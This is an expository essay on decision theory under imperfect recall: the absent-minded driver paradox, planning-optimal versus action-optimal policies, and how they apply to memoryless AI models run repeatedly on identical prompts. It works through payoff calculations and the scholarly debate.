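# Planning-Optimal and Action-Optimal Choice for AI Models Run in Memoryless Repeated Episodes

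## Models that cannot tell one episode from another

A developer can run the same AI model many times on the same input, and unless someone adds a memory, each run starts with no information from earlier runs. Here, an episode is one such run, and a model is memoryless if its choice depends only on what it sees in the current episode. For memoryless agents, the rule that looks best before any episode starts can seem to differ from the choice that looks best during one. This is an old problem in decision theory. Economists encountered it in the 1990s in a puzzle about a forgetful driver, and philosophers encountered a closely related one in the Sleeping Beauty problem, about a woman who loses her memory of having woken.

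Suppose a company's scheduler starts a model at 1 a.m. and again at 2 a.m., each time with the same prompt about a faulty server. In each episode, the model either restarts the server or leaves it alone. Exactly one restart clears the fault, which is worth 6 to the company. With no restart, the fault lasts until morning, which is worth 2. Two restarts corrupt the data, which is worth 0. The prompt includes neither the time nor the server's current state, so the model has no way to distinguish the two episodes.

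Suppose for now that the rule must name one fixed action. Someone who writes a single rule for both episodes picks "always leave it alone", worth 2, over "always restart", worth 0. Someone who judges one episode by itself, and expects the other to follow that rule, finds that restarting now would be worth 6. But the other episode runs the same model on the same words, so any reasoning that leads to a restart at one o'clock also leads to one at two o'clock, and the company loses its data.

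### Trees, information sets and recall

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a decision tree. In the definition used in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), the tree starts at a root, each branch is an action, and each end point has a payoff. The agent moves at some points, and chance moves at others with fixed probabilities, as it would if the fault had a one-in-ten chance of clearing by itself. The server tree has no chance moves. It has a root for the one o'clock choice, two points for the two o'clock choice (one after a restart, one after no restart) and four end points worth 0, 6, 6 and 2. If the two episodes ran side by side, the tree would still place one above the other, but the order would make no difference as long as neither episode could see what the other did.

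An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. All three decision points in the server tree belong to one information set because the prompt is the same at each. Every point in the set must offer the same actions, since the agent could otherwise use the differences to tell the points apart.

Such sets also arise without any forgetting. A card player who cannot see an opponent's hand cannot tell several situations apart, but she may still remember every card played so far. She has perfect recall, which means that at each of her information sets she can reconstruct which information sets she passed through and what she did there. An agent that cannot do this has imperfect recall. Harold Kuhn introduced the notion of perfect recall in 1953. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forgetful footballer taking a penalty.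 She picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, and can score only if the two picks agree. By the second pick she has forgotten the first.

Unlike the footballer, who knows she is making her second pick, an absentminded agent cannot tell which pick it is making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) named and defined absentmindedness in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. It occurs when one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Their driver reaches a highway exit and cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. They add that the cause need not be a failing memory, since a driver may have a perfect picture of every intersection and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. In the server case, every course of events passes through the information set twice. Tewolde and colleagues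 define the degree of absentmindedness as the largest number of times any course of events passes through the same information set, so a model started a thousand times on one prompt to settle one matter has degree 1,000.

Absentmindedness also narrows the range of possible plans. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from ordinary forgetfulness on this ground in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. A forgetful agent has a distinct decision rule for each choice, whereas an absentminded agent has one rule and draws from it repeatedly. The footballer can decide in advance on "left, then left" and needs no memory to carry it out. The server model cannot follow "restart at one, leave it alone at two" because it does not know the hour.

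The model can have a policy, which gives the probability of each action at each information set, with a fresh random draw at every visit. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy. "Always leave it alone" is a policy, and so is "restart with probability one half". A footballer who tossed one coin beforehand and followed the result at both picks would be relying on a form of memory, so Tewolde and colleagues exclude such schemes.

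The expected payoff of a policy is the average of the end-point payoffs, each weighted by the probability that the policy leads there. Write r for the probability of a restart in each episode. Exactly one restart then has probability 2r(1 − r), and no restart has probability (1 − r)², so the expected payoff is

6 × 2r(1 − r) + 2 × (1 − r)².

Restarting with probability 1/2 gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, better than the 2 from the best fixed action. The squares appear because the same r applies twice along one path.

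When a model cannot tell one episode from another, two standards for a good policy can differ. A policy is planning-optimal when no other policy has a higher expected payoff, judged before the first episode. It is action-optimal when the model cannot gain by choosing differently in one episode while all the others follow the policy. Action-optimality assumes that the choice in one episode does not affect the choice in any other, even one with exactly the same screen. The terms come from Aumann, Hart and Perry, who contrast a "planning stage" with an "action stage" in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call the action-stage standard the modified multiselves approach, since it treats each visit to a decision point as a separate self.

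In the server case, "always leave it alone" is neither planning-optimal nor action-optimal. Restarting in either episode would give a better result if the other episode left the server alone, and tossing a coin is a better plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find that a paradox remains once the agent may randomize, while Aumann and colleagues find no real conflict between the two standards.

### Many runs as one forgetful agent

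Nothing so far requires us to treat two runs, perhaps on two machines, as one agent. The case for doing so rests on John Isbell's 1957 interpretation of imperfect recall, in which the decision-maker is an organization of many agents who have the same interests and act on different occasions. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that the organization can behave forgetfully either because it has to keep the instructions to successive agents simple or because its agents cannot communicate well. Together, the agents' instructions form a strategy. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) still uses this interpretation when it lets a single agent with imperfect recall stand for a whole team.

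A memoryless model fits the reading closely, perhaps more closely than any human organization does. Its trained weights and prompt serve as the instructions. A head office can send each branch different instructions, but identical runs on identical prompts all have the same ones, which puts them in one information set.

The organization reading leaves open what the members may pass to one another. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can order it to open fire. Agents who can pass on orders could change a plan halfway, and a theory of what they should do would have to allow for that. A memoryless model cannot pass information or orders from one episode to the next.

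Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that decision problems can and should be set up so that no agent occupies two points on the same path. The driver then becomes two independent agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the resulting game fits no physical description of the situation. This objection seems right for a lone driver, but it is weak for a model run on two machines, where an observer would find two separate runs.

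Their further objection carries over better. Two independent agents may settle into different roles, and in the server case that would be ideal, because one restarts, the other refrains, and the company gets 6. Copies of one memoryless model can do this only by luck, because nothing marks out the copy that ought to act. Modelling the copies as a single agent with a single policy captures that limit, while modelling them as two independent agents captures it only if the theorist also requires them to behave alike.

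Designers often have reasons to make a computer system forget, or to build it in a way that a model of forgetting describes well. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) reject the objection that computers, unlike people, have no need to forget. Forgetting by design is also easier to model than human forgetting, because it follows predictable rules.

Privacy is one reason a model may be unable to tell one episode from another. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a car whose AI takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. The AI keeps no record of the event, perhaps to spare the owner embarrassment or a higher insurance premium, so it meets every emergency as if it were the first. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People will hesitate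 to tell it their HIV status unless it is designed to delete everything about the candidates it turns down.

Distance between the parts of a system has the same effect. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues (2023), an operator installs a content recommender on many people's phones and then cannot communicate with the phones for a day. Each phone must choose content without knowing what the others are showing. If they all follow the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the operator learns very little. Copying a system creates similar uncertainty, even with no operator in charge. Conitzer and Oesterheld suppose that half of all households install an assistant on one device and the other half on two, so a copy cannot tell whether it is the only one in the house.

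Safety testing is another reason to make episodes indistinguishable, because an evaluator can learn about an agent's later behavior from a simulation only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) applies these points to large language models, among other agents, and treats the literature on the absent-minded driver as directly relevant whenever someone erases an agent's memory.

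Isbell's reading fits the phones, which all serve one operator with one aim, better than the household assistants, which serve different families. Copies that pursue different people's interests are no longer an organization with a common goal. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and treats the boundary of the agent as something for designers to decide. In Conitzer's account, what an AI system recalls can range from nothing to everything about every user, shared instantly among all its nodes. If a machine's memory goes blank each time it begins to represent a new user, it may be more natural to speak of several agents than of one forgetful agent. The single-agent description is therefore strongest where the runs share both their instructions and their stake in the outcome.

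### Which present systems lack memory

A language model in ordinary use does not change its weights between conversations. Information about the current conversation is held in its context window, the text it can process at once. *Claude Memory Limitations (And Why Code Beats Chat)*, an anonymous guide to Anthropic's assistant Claude and so a weak authority, gives the default window as 200,000 tokens (word fragments) in January 2026 and distinguishes it from memory because its contents are temporary. Without an added memory feature, a new conversation starts with no record of earlier ones.

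The full server problem requires episodes with identical inputs and a joint outcome, so starting each episode without memory is not enough to create it. Conversations with two different users usually differ enough in wording to tell them apart, and each has its own outcome. A developer meets both requirements by sending a model the same question twenty times and acting on the majority answer. Scheduled jobs with a fixed prompt and automatic retries after a crash come close, provided the prompt contains no timestamp or log.

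Parallel copies satisfy the assumption about memory most completely. A provider can serve many conversations at once from the same weights, and no copy sees another's context unless a developer has built a channel between them, so teams of agents that exchange messages fall outside the assumption. How much a model can work out about its own situation is a separate uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists limited knowledge of the deployment context among the things that can make a model unsafe.

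Products with memory across sessions usually break the assumption only in part. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these tools, describes how Claude keeps a separate memory for each project a user sets up. Two episodes in different projects can therefore have no information about each other. In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), Anthropic announced that the memory would persist across chat and Cowork, its desktop agent for jobs with several steps, and that users could see, edit or delete it. By default, the memory omits sensitive subjects such as health, religion and political beliefs. If a user mentions a diagnosis on Monday and has left the default in place, Claude will remember a good deal on Tuesday, but not the diagnosis.

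Piccione and Rubinstein assume that their decision-maker may not use any external device to keep track of what it would otherwise forget. Developers now routinely supply such devices. The anonymous guide describes a memory tool, in beta testing, that lets Claude read and write files that persist after the conversation ends. If the server model has such a file, the one o'clock episode can restart the server and record that it has done so. The two o'clock episode then reads the note and leaves the server alone, so the company gets 6 every time, compared with an average of 3.5 from the coin toss. The note splits the information set in two. This doesn't help two copies that start at the same moment, since each reads the file before the other has written to it.

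## The absent-minded driver and the conflict between plan and choice

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a forgetful driver who has no written record like the server model's shared file. He is sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second exit of the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. At an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, because he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows while still in the bar that he will have this problem.

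Both intersections lie in one information set. The driver reaches the second only if he continues at the first, whereas the two server runs both happen whatever the model does.

### The driver without a coin

Suppose first that the driver must choose one fixed action. If he always exits, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0, and if he always continues, he reaches the motel and gets 1. Neither plan gets him home, so his best fixed plan is never to exit.

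He drives off with that plan and comes to an intersection. Always continuing takes him through each intersection once per trip, so he thinks there is a 50% chance that this is the first. Exiting gives him 0 if it is the first and 4 if it is the second, an average of 2. Continuing gives him 1 from either place. He now wants to exit, although nothing unexpected has happened and he still ranks the three destinations as he did in the bar.

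If he acts on this reasoning, he gets 0, because he would reason the same way at the first intersection and exit there. The expected payoff of 2 assumes an even chance that he is at the second intersection, which he reaches only if he reasons differently at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the argument then becomes circular. Once the driver infers that he would have exited at the first intersection, he must conclude that he is still there and should continue. But if he continues for that reason, he will do so at both intersections, which restores the even odds and makes exiting look worth 2 again. If he can only exit for certain or continue for certain, he never reaches a stable answer.

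Aumann and colleagues expected Piccione and Rubinstein to agree that this version is not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the critics. They think the paradox appears here in full strength, because rational choice is always choice from a given set of alternatives, and that set may not include a randomizing device.

### The driver with a coin

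Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, gives the driver a selection of coins with different biases. She picks one, tosses it at each intersection and exits if it lands heads. Let p be the continue-probability, the chance that she goes straight on at each of the two intersections. A trip can end in three ways.

| Ending | Payoff | Probability | Probability when p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area (first exit) | 0 | 1 − p | 1/3 |
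| Home (second exit) | 4 | p(1 − p) | 2/9 |
| Motel (no exit) | 1 | p² | 4/9 |

The expected payoff, judged from the bar, is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of U is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where U = 4/3. The planning-optimal policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3. Its expected payoff is higher than the best fixed plan's payoff of 1, because randomizing lets the driver sometimes continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, even though he can't tell them apart. A fair coin would give him the best chance of getting home, one in four, but an expected payoff of only 5/4. The best p is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because the motel is better than the disastrous area.

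The driver adopts the 2/3 policy, sets off and reaches an intersection. Write a for the probability he gives to being at the first one. If he is there, the whole problem lies ahead of him and a policy p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 1 by continuing and 4 by exiting, so p is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

V(p) = a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p) = 4(1 − a) + (7a − 3)p − 3ap².

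The slope of V is 7a − 3 − 6ap. Setting it to zero gives p = (7a − 3)/(6a). When a is below 3/7 this is negative, and the best he can do is to exit for certain. The re-planned choice is therefore

p = max(0, (7a − 3)/(6a)).

The formula gives 2/3 at a = 1 and less at every lower value of a, so the driver keeps his original plan only if he is sure that he has not yet passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable, since the plan takes him past the first exit on two trips in three. They set a at 0.6 by counting visits, since nine trips under the plan include nine visits to the first intersection and six to the second. With a = 0.6, the formula gives 1.2/3.6 = 1/3. Schwarz calculates that the new policy is worth 9/5 at the intersection, compared with 8/5 for the old one.

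*Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023) ends its retelling differently, with a driver who holds the same belief but wants to leave the highway for certain. Leaving for certain is worth 0.4 × 4 = 8/5, which is more than continuing for certain (worth 1) but only equal to the value of his existing plan. By the formula above, the policy he would prefer to his plan is to continue with probability 1/3.

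Acting on the temptation lowers the driver's average payoff. If he switches to continuing with probability 1/3 at every intersection, he earns U(1/3) = 1 on an average trip, which is the most he could earn without randomizing.

When the driver reaches an intersection, his expected payoff rises even if he keeps to the plan. Out of nine average trips under the 2/3 policy, three end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel. The total payoff is 12, or 4/3 per trip. The three bad trips pass through one intersection each and the other six pass through two, making fifteen visits. Averaged over visits, the payoff is 24/15 = 8/5, because the trips that go well count twice. Grove and Halpern, in a response to the original paper, imagine offering the driver 4/3 to call off the trip. In the bar he would think this a fair price, but at the first exit he would refuse it, even though he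 had known he would get there.

### Following the new plan to its end

The driver who moves from 2/3 to 1/3 follows a re-planning rule. At a visit, he chooses the best policy for this visit and any later one, while holding fixed his belief about where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if the driver never has a reason, under this rule, to change it at a visit. It is well known that for an agent with perfect recall, a policy is time consistent exactly when it is optimal. For the absent-minded driver, the optimal policy is not time consistent, and a policy can be time consistent without being optimal.

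Suppose he has been following a policy with continue-probability q. For each visit to the first intersection there are q visits to the second on average, so a = 1/(1 + q). Putting this into the formula for the re-planned choice gives

p = 2/3 − q/2.

If the driver has been continuing with probability 2/3, the rule moves him to 1/3. If he had been following 1/3 all along, it would move him to 1/2, then to 5/12, then to 11/24. Each step halves the distance to 4/9 and lands on the other side of it. The rule returns the policy it started from only at q = 4/9, so the only time-consistent policy is to exit with probability 5/9. That policy has an expected payoff of U(4/9) = 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the original plan and 1.25 for a fair coin.

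Two errors in the original papers can confuse anyone who checks these numbers. In Section 7 of the 1997 paper, Piccione and Rubinstein once give the optimal probability of exiting as 2/3, but it is 1/3, as they write elsewhere. In their reply, they once give 5/9 as the time-consistent probability of continuing, but 5/9 is the probability of exiting.

The rule goes wrong because it counts the second intersection twice. Under the 2/3 policy, a driver at the first intersection gains 2 by continuing rather than exiting. At the second he loses 3 by continuing, but he gets there on only two trips in three, so the loss averages 2 per trip. The gain and loss cancel, which is why 2/3 is optimal. The re-planning driver counts the second intersection once as a place he may reach from the first, and again as the place where he may be now. The extra weight pushes him toward exiting. Aumann and colleagues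 have him choose for the present visit only, which counts each intersection once and gives him no reason to depart from the 2/3 policy.

More visits can make the loss larger. Tewolde and colleagues describe a highway with three intersections, where the third exit pays 10, the earlier ones pay 0 and the motel pays 1. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, for an expected payoff of about 1.83. The only policy that re-planning leaves unchanged is to continue with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.54. The driver loses about 16 per cent of the best expected payoff, compared with 11 per cent on the shorter road.

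Repetition alone does not cause the conflict. If the server model can randomize, its best policy is to restart with probability 2/5, which has an expected payoff of 3.6. A model that re-plans during an episode assigns equal probability to being in the one o'clock run and the two o'clock run. If it is in the earlier run, it is choosing for both, and 2/5 is still best. If it is in the later run, and the earlier one followed the policy, every restart probability yields 3.6. The model has no reason to change its policy because a restart is equally useful at either hour, whereas the driver should act differently at his two intersections.

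The conflict can also arise when the best plan involves no chance. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent chooses between left and right twice, cannot tell the two occasions apart, and then makes a final choice without remembering how he got there. Going left all three times is worth 1, going left, then right, then right is worth 3, and every other sequence is worth 0. The best policy is always to go left. But when the agent reaches the repeated choice, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either occasion, so going right from then on seems worth 1.5.

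Schwarz regards the fixed belief in the re-planning rule as a mistake. If the driver would adopt the new policy wherever he was, he would have adopted it at the first intersection too, and 0.6 is then the wrong belief. Holding the belief fixed does make sense on one reading of Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, where the old policy brought the driver to this point and the new one governs the rest of the trip. But he then has to suppose that he kept to the old policy at any earlier intersection, where he had the same reasons to drop it. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that their criterion is very strong, since it presumes that the driver can commit himself to a future course of action, and that this expectation is naive if he knows that he may revise his plan again.

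### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two principles that normally agree. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan does not need to reconsider it when carrying it out, unless his information or preferences have changed. The driver was certain that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed, so he should stick to his plan. The second is that he should maximize his expected payoff at each moment, given his current beliefs. At the intersection he believes that he may already have passed the first exit, so he should exit, or at least exit more often than he planned.

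*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes how a plan that is optimal for an agent today may not be optimal for the same agent later. For example, someone may resolve on Sunday to give up smoking on Monday, then prefer to smoke when Monday comes. If she cannot bind herself in advance, it is rational for her to predict what she will do later and choose today's action accordingly. Economists have worked on this approach since the 1950s.

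Piccione and Rubinstein write that such inconsistency usually arises because the agent's tastes change, or because the agent learns something about the moves of chance while carrying out the plan. Neither happens to the driver, who simply reaches the intersection, as he knew he would. The standard remedy, which treats each information set as a separate player who cannot control the others, does not help him much. The driver has only one information set, so he becomes a single player who still controls both intersections, and the only policy that satisfies him is again to exit with probability 5/9.

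Milano and Perea reject what they call the "no news assumption", that the driver learns nothing when he sees an exit. They divide the trip into two periods and combine these with the three destinations, which gives six possible situations. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out the one in which it is already the second period and he left the highway in the first. For them, a driver who changes his mind is updating on evidence. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the driver's evaluation changes when he learns that his circumstances have changed. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), he adds that the driver had expected this change and only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

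The driver learns at the exit that he is still on the highway, but this seems a weak reason to drop the plan. In the bar, he already knew that he would have to choose only while still on the highway, and he made the plan for those moments. A planner can take information into account beforehand if it will arrive at every moment of choice.

The first principle fails when applied to every judgement of value. Aumann, Hart and Perry show this in *The Forgetful Passenger*, where a passenger rides along a similar road and the car continues at each intersection with probability one half. He can buy lottery tickets at $30 each, and a ticket pays $100 if the car goes past both exits. At the start, a ticket is worth $25, so he should refuse it. If he can buy one at each intersection, always buying earns him an average profit of $5, because he holds two tickets on the trips where tickets are likelier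 to win. He is right to buy on the road what he refused at the start, even though he learns nothing unexpected on the way. His plans still agree with his actions, because buying at every intersection is also a good plan when judged from the start. Only his valuation of a ticket changes, whereas the re-planning driver changes the policy itself and does worse as a result.

People revise their plans in this situation. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, had participants play a game of absentmindedness and recorded their choices separately at the planning and action stages. Planning and action choices differed systematically across four variations of the experiment and ten sets of payoffs. This result describes behaviour and gives little evidence about which choice was rational.

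### What Piccione and Rubinstein concluded

The original paper calls commitment to the policy that is best from the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but it takes no firm view on why the reasoning at the intersection fails. One possible solution it explores is the modified multiselves approach. Another would be to give up maximizing expected payoff in cases like this one. Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the standard foundation for that principle, assumes that states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. "Being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

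Their reply to the critics gives a software version of the paradox. A program computes the rational policy for any highway of this kind, and the driver runs it at each intersection. After seeing the result, he can type Y to have the program carry it out, or N to have the program erase itself and install a replacement that continues with a stated probability p* from then on. Suppose the result is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. By the formula for V, typing N then gives him a higher expected payoff than the 8/5 he expects from typing Y, for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. This is paradoxical because the program has already worked out the rational policy, so it seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is. Typing Y maximizes his expected payoff for every p* only if the program's result is 4/9.

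This version removes one objection to re-planning. A human driver may be unable to settle at one intersection what he will do at the next, but typing N settles it, and a model's run could do the same if it could overwrite the instructions for later runs. The belief that makes typing N tempting remains doubtful. A driver inclined to type N would do so at the first intersection, so he would never see the question at the second. With p* = 1/3 he would earn 1 per trip instead of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein do not offer the test as a proof that 4/9 is right, and they remark that it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. One such test would be an offer in the bar to exchange 4/9 for 2/3.

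Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies to their paper by whether the driver plans before he sets out and whether he can control at one moment what he does later. Battigalli lets him plan, but lets him revise his later behaviour only at information sets that the plan would never reach. Halpern lets him re-plan only when he first arrives at an information set. Gilboa models him as two independent agents with no planning stage. Aumann and colleagues keep the planning stage but let the driver control only his present action. All four conclude that he should exit with probability 1/3. In a further approach that Lipman describes, the policy the driver picks at an intersection also holds at every later one, which again leads to exiting with probability 5/9.

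Piccione and Rubinstein find Halpern's assumption hard to make sense of. The driver might reason that he would change his plan at the first opportunity, so if he wants to change it now, he must be at the first intersection. But then he should also draw a conclusion from wanting to keep the plan, and in that case he could be at the second intersection.

More recent work still tends to support the original plan. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), which rebuilds the theory of decision trees with a more general treatment of chance, splits the driver into two agents and finds that the paradox "evaporates", leaving a continue-probability of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in 1997 that they were not surprised that the paradox disappears once someone fixes the assumptions the story leaves open. They said they were still confused about its resolution because the experts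 had fixed those assumptions in such different ways.

Aumann and colleagues had objected that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver decide at one intersection what he will do at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what mysterious process lets him believe that changing his mind now is a one-time event that won't affect what he does at the next intersection, where he will face identical circumstances.

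## Aumann, Hart and Perry: choosing only for the present visit

The reply by Aumann and colleagues rests on two premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their answer to it. First, a driver at an intersection can decide only what he does there, not what he does at the other intersection. Second, he knows that whatever reasoning holds at one intersection also holds at the other. In an early version Aumann and colleagues called the analysis behind the paradox "unsound", and in the revision of December 1996 they softened this to "questionable". They kept the conclusion that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, and that this involves no inconsistency.

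If the driver controls only the present visit, he chooses between exiting and continuing here. The same reasoning applies at the other intersection, so he should expect to follow the same policy there. To test a policy, he assumes that he follows it at the other visit and works out which act is better at this one. The policy is action-optimal if it never has him choose the worse act here.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this test near the end of their original paper, where they thank Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. The two sides therefore agree on the calculation but disagree about whether a rational driver has to reason this way.

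### The gain from continuing at one visit

Suppose the driver's policy is to continue with probability p at every intersection. If he weights each intersection by how often he expects to visit it, he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + p) and at the second with probability p/(1 + p).

If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. Exiting is therefore worth

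4p/(1 + p).

If he continues from the first intersection, he drives on to the second and follows the policy there, which is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. If he continues from the second, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

(4 − 3p)/(1 + p) + p/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

The gain from continuing rather than exiting is the difference,

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* entry in Arbital, an online reference work, gives the same formula. The denominator is always positive, so the better act depends only on the sign of 4 − 6p.

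| Policy: continue with probability | Chance of being at the first intersection | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Better act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Equal |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

A driver who expects to continue with probability below 2/3 does better to continue now, and one who expects to continue with probability above 2/3 does better to exit. He has no reason to depart from his policy only if he continues with probability exactly 2/3, which is also the best plan from the bar. The re-planning rule leaves only the policy of continuing with probability 4/9 unchanged, but a driver who follows that policy would gain about 0.51 by continuing for certain at the present visit.

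The slope of the expected payoff judged from the bar is also 4 − 6p, and this is not a coincidence. Continuing rather than exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses 3 at the second, which the driver reaches on a fraction p of his trips, so the total is 4 − 3p − 3p. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best policy passes this test in every decision problem of the kind they define, though other policies may pass it too.

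The server model from the opening section can run the same check without any belief about the hour, because both of its episodes happen whatever it does. If the other episode restarts the server with probability r, restarting now is worth 6(1 − r). Leaving the server alone is worth 6r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + 4r. The two are equal at r = 2/5, which is also the restart probability in the best plan.

At the stable policy, the driver is indifferent between exiting, continuing and randomizing with any probabilities, because all are worth 8/5 at the present visit. His present interests therefore give him no reason either to leave the plan or to follow it. But a driver who always breaks the tie by exiting will exit at the first intersection and get 0, and one who always breaks it by continuing will reach the motel and get 1. Aumann and colleagues answer that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his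 two visits only at the planning stage, before he sets out. On their view, he needs the plan to know which of the equally good acts to take, and he consults his present interests only to check that they give him no reason to abandon it. A model that worked out the best act afresh in each episode and broke ties by a fixed rule would do worse than one that remembered or recomputed the plan.

### When the driver has no coin

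The top and bottom rows of the table cover the driver who must choose a fixed action. If his policy is always to exit, he would rather continue, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0. If his policy is always to continue, he would rather exit, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1. So no fixed action is action-optimal, although there is a best fixed plan, which is to continue at both intersections and get 1 at the motel.

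*Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes a circularity that Piccione and Rubinstein had noticed in the driver's beliefs. Whichever act she settles on, the other then looks better to her. Milano and Perea describe Schwarz's suggestion that, because each act gains appeal as she leans towards the other, she may settle into a state of indecision in which she is just confident enough of continuing that the two look equally good. That level of confidence is either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on a further assumption about how her two choices are related. This describes her state of mind but gives her no way to choose between the acts, and she still has to do one of them.

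Aumann and colleagues set this case aside as less interesting, which seems fair for a driver who can toss a coin. It is harder to set aside for software, because a developer can run a language model so that it always produces its most probable output, and identical episodes then give identical answers. In the server case, the best plan for such a model, "always leave it alone", is not action-optimal. "Always restart" is not action-optimal either, since an episode that expects the other to restart gets 0 by restarting too and 6 by leaving the server alone. A designer who relied on action-optimality alone would therefore have no policy to give such a model.

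### A change of mind as evidence

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the premises of Aumann and colleagues are possible and even plausible, but they reject the claim that no other understanding of the driver's problem is correct. In asking about the "mysterious psychic process", they challenge the step in which the driver imagines exiting now while his behaviour at the other visit stays the same. They ask why a change of mind at one visit should be no evidence about what he does at the other.

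Aumann and colleagues can reply that evidence is beside the point, because a choice at one intersection does not cause the choice at the other. If two clocks of the same make have always agreed, the time on one is excellent evidence of the time on the other, but pushing the first clock's hands forward does not move the second's. On this picture, a driver who considers departing from his policy is like someone considering whether to move the hands of one clock.

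The comparison fails at the point Piccione and Rubinstein care about. The driver departs from the policy only if his own reasoning leads him to, and by the second premise he reasons the same way at the other intersection. A departure would then be more like a design fault that both clocks share. Aumann and colleagues use the sameness of the reasoning to decide which policies are candidates, but set it aside while the driver tests a candidate. Game theorists normally judge each player's possible departure with the others' behaviour held fixed, but the other players are usually different people, and here the other player is the driver himself at the other intersection.

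In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein presented the two ways of reasoning as opposite assumptions. Under the modified multiselves approach, the driver treats his behaviour at any later visit to the same information set as fixed, whatever he is thinking of doing now. Under the other assumption, he expects to follow at any later visit whichever rule he adopts now, which leads him to exit with probability 5/9. They found both assumptions somewhat appealing and thought neither "universally valid".

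The rival assumption keeps the driver's belief about his position fixed, which Schwarz criticizes. It treats the present choice as a guide to later visits but ignores what that choice implies about earlier ones. Milano and Perea go further than Piccione and Rubinstein. They object to every approach that splits the driver into two agents, because both are stages of one person with the same reasoning and mental resources. If one would reach a different conclusion, so would the other, so it is natural to suppose that their choices change together. Milano and Perea also let the belief about position change, and their driver continues with probability √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. That policy earns about 1.28 on an average trip, compared with 4/3 for the plan made in the bar. Linking the two choices is therefore not enough to recover the best plan. The result also depends on how the driver forms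 his belief about where he is.

Aumann and colleagues complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had not produced an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that nobody could produce the barber of the logical puzzle either, since he would have to shave exactly the people who don't shave themselves. They argued that they had already given a scenario if it may include the way the driver reasons, and that no scenario could show a paradox if his reasoning must come from assumptions chosen to make his behaviour consistent.

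Aumann, Hart and Perry come closest to meeting the demand with their program that offers to replace itself, and this example challenges the premise that the driver controls only the present visit. A driver who types N fixes the continue-probability at p* for the rest of the trip. A driver who expects always to type Y, which keeps the program's answer, will be tempted to type N for any p* between 0 and 2/3.

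The trouble is that the new key also changes the problem that the driver faces in the bar. Take p* = 1/3 and let n be the probability that he types N whenever the program asks him. Typing N at the first intersection is worth 1. If he types Y there, he reaches the second intersection two times in three, where typing N is worth 3 and typing Y is worth 2. His expected payoff from the bar is

n + (1 − n) × (2/3) × (2 + n) = 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3.

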